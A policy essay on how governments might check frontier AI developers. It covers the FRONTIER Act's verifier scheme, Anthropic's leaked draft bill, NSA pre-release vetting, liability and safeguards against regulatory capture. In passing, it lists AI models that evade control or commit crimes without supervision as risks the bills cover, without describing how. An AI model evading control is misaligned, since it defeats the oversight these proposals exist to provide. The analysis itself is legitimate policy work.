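The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company that promises to run a useless test every week, and does so, could pass the audit but should fail verification.

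The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains several protections against audits biased in a developer's favor. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's agreement to promote Anthropic's tools would bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

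Verifiers would have to disclose where their money comes from and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. Officials could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. These extra assessments resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but developers would still choose their regular verifiers, while the factories in that experiment could not choose theirs.

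Under the bill, a developer also may not knowingly "convey a false impression" about the required topics in its public reports on new models. A company that deliberately hid failed tests could therefore break the law even if every sentence it published was true.

The standard that verifiers must apply is more troubling, because they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is partly a value judgment about how many cures for disease would justify a small chance of a massacre. Under the bill, a private organisation hired by the developer would make that judgment first, and voters could not remove it.

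Three other details could weaken the law. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't respond if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation. Verification becomes mandatory only a year after the government licenses a verifier with the capacity to do the work. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill also leaves out the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' earlier draft, even though an employee may be the first to notice that a company has misled its verifier.

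If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the model suspended. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court.

The bill was still in committee in early December, and Trahan was rewriting it. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the sponsors' earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it harmful overall because it would have overridden state laws even more broadly (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Trahan released a summary in November under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group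 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead alone, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. The current Congress ends in early January, and members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one.

The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, told a panel in December that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The concern is reasonable, though small businesses are exempt from most frontier laws. Schruers's group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561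 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so legislators who quote the total would be relying mostly on the industry's own assumptions.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had shown privately to congressional offices. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and get independent evaluations. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent danger, Commerce could ask a federal judge to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other part of the government could suspend it.

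Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised Anthropic's bill for letting the government block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 use the same numbers, so the criticism, which may be right, applies to all three.

The draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in how much power it gives the government. Bullock wrote that Anthropic deserved some credit for a "pretty reasonable" bill, but called it weaker in two important ways, because it would give officials almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut down a dangerous model. The draft also lists fewer dangers, covering only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical and nuclear weapons and serious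 crimes that a model commits without supervision, such as theft. But Bullock thought Anthropic's draft gave auditors better access to information.

Anthropic has its own reason to prefer a judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the Trump administration forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock, too, thought limiting the shutdown power might make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. A court would protect developers from a president who dislikes them. But it would also give a company with excellent lawyers and engineers a chance to out-argue a small government team while the danger continued.

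In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator thezvi objected most to the bill's override of state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, and thezvi thought this bill didn't come close to that.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that legislators had wanted to see the company's published framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi called the response an improvement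 but still unacceptable.

This is close to what Hauser warned about, since a regulated company wrote legal text and gave it to legislators. But outside experts found the weaknesses within days of the leak. Legislators could get the same scrutiny without a leak if they published every draft that a company or campaign group sent them.

### Should private organisations check developers?

Supporters of private verification argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed laws. Fathom wants the government to set one public standard and let licensed organisations compete to find the best ways of checking whether it is met. Its head, Andrew Freedman, says that even perfect rules won't work if they are fixed, but that verifiers can be accountable for real-world outcomes. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping technical standards out of the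 law itself.

Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in the 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that joined would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If the government withdrew a careless verifier's licence, the developers that verifier had certified would lose their protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid the most lenient verifier.

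The most immediate objection is that the world's few dozen evaluation organisations are too few for the job. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls existing AI assurance work fragmented and largely ad hoc. The methods are unfinished as well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A law could create demand for verifiers, as Fathom hopes, but licensing them would not make immature tests reliable.

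Verifiers may also compete to please their clients, and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to stop them. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from a developer that would leave after a harsh report, and losing its licence would cost the verifier $200 million. If leniency came to light only after a disaster, and the yearly chance of a disaster were 1%, leniency would cost the verifier an average of $2 million a year but preserve $20 million a year in revenue.

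Officials could change this calculation by checking the verifiers' work. If they repeated a quarter of the assessments and caught half of the lenient ones they repeated, a lenient verifier would have a 12.5% chance of losing its licence. Leniency would then cost it $25 million on average, and it would do better to be strict. The power to order extra assessments could therefore be one of the most useful parts of the FRONTIER Act, but only if the government has the staff to use it often.

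The FRONTIER Act also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless someone can prove wilful misconduct. The practical reason is that a small non-profit couldn't insure itself against a disaster costing billions. But the immunity is hard to reconcile with Freedman's claim that verifiers are accountable for outcomes. A careless verifier might lose its licence, but the victims couldn't sue it for compensation.

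Some critics worry that the costs will favour large companies. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposed thresholds would both exempt start-ups from the audits. But a $10 million yearly audit would still equal 3% of AI spending for a company at the bottom of the large tier, and only 0.3% for one that spent ten times as much.

### Should the government do the checking?

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. In November 2026, he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a powerful model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days,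 or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release.

Mandatory vetting relies less on the developer's word than any of the other proposals, and developers can't refuse it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for it, points out that companies can leave a voluntary scheme whenever they like. But if the government missed its vetting deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an agency with too few experts might let a dangerous model through.

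Giving officials this power also carries political risks. In June the government used export controls against Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, this amounted to a licensing system that no law had created. The Center for American Progress called the government's arrangement "voluntary" in name only. A law that set deadlines and required officials to give reasons would be better. But if the evidence stayed secret, outsiders would struggle to tell a sound NSA decision from a political one, so people with clearances who don't answer to the president would need to oversee the reviews.

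### Liability

Another option is to let people sue after a model harms them. A court doesn't have to rely on what a developer claimed before release, because it can look at what happened and order the company to hand over its documents. Lawsuits did more than regulators to make the tobacco companies' internal documents public.

Several recent proposals would rely more on liability. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would strengthen the common law, which judges develop case by case, and create a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Semafor reported that Congressman Ro Khanna's plan also includes liability and criminal penalties for companies.

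Liability works best for harms that are common and not too large, such as harm from bad medical advice, and much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to pay $2 billion for a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage. Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap, if insurers were willing to cover such a large and uncertain loss.

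Victims also have to show that the model caused the harm, which could be very difficult after a biological attack. A court deciding whether a developer was careless may look at what other developers do, so standards that the companies agreed among themselves under the White House accord could protect them. Liability reduces officials' dependence on companies' claims about future safety, but courts will still need good records and independent experts.

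### Safeguards against capture

Public technical staff probably offer the best protection, because they help officials check companies' claims as well as resist their influence. In a 2014 study of business-backed "model bills" in American states, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators with less time, staff and experience were more likely to copy them. The finding is a correlation, but it fits Chilukuri's account of how companies gain influence. The British testers who checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos are a more direct example of what government experts can do.

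Publishing records of officials' meetings with companies costs little. The European Commission has done this for its most senior officials since 2014, and journalists and researchers use the records to see who gets access. The evidence that publication changes decisions is much weaker, and lobbyists can avoid disclosure by making an informal phone call. The main benefit is that outsiders can investigate influence without waiting for a leak.

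A cooling-off period stops officials from lobbying their former colleagues for a year or more after they leave. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients were apparently paying for connections as well as knowledge, so a ban on using those connections makes sense.

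But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in a 2015 study of the US financial regulator that lawyers who later joined firms defending accused companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. Banning staff from taking any later job in the industry could therefore drive away good people without making enforcement stricter. A temporary ban on lobbying their old office seems a better compromise for AI, where governments already struggle to hire.

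Funding for civil society would let more groups read technical documents and answer companies' arguments. Many American states pay a public advocate to represent consumers when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. A 2014 study by Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found an association between these advocates and decisions more favourable to consumers. The result may not apply to AI policy, which is less like a negotiation over one price. Civil society groups already cite more evidence than businesses do, so money might help them most with getting access to models and reading long submissions. An independent body should award the funding, because a minister could use it to reward friendly groups.

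Experts who advise governments should disclose their interests, but disclosure can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they didn't disclose this incentive, and about $24 when they had to. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the difference.

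An AI expert who has declared shares in a developer might likewise feel freer to argue for its position, and officials might not know how much to discount the advice. They should still consult that expert, who may know things nobody else does, but someone without shares should draft the rule.
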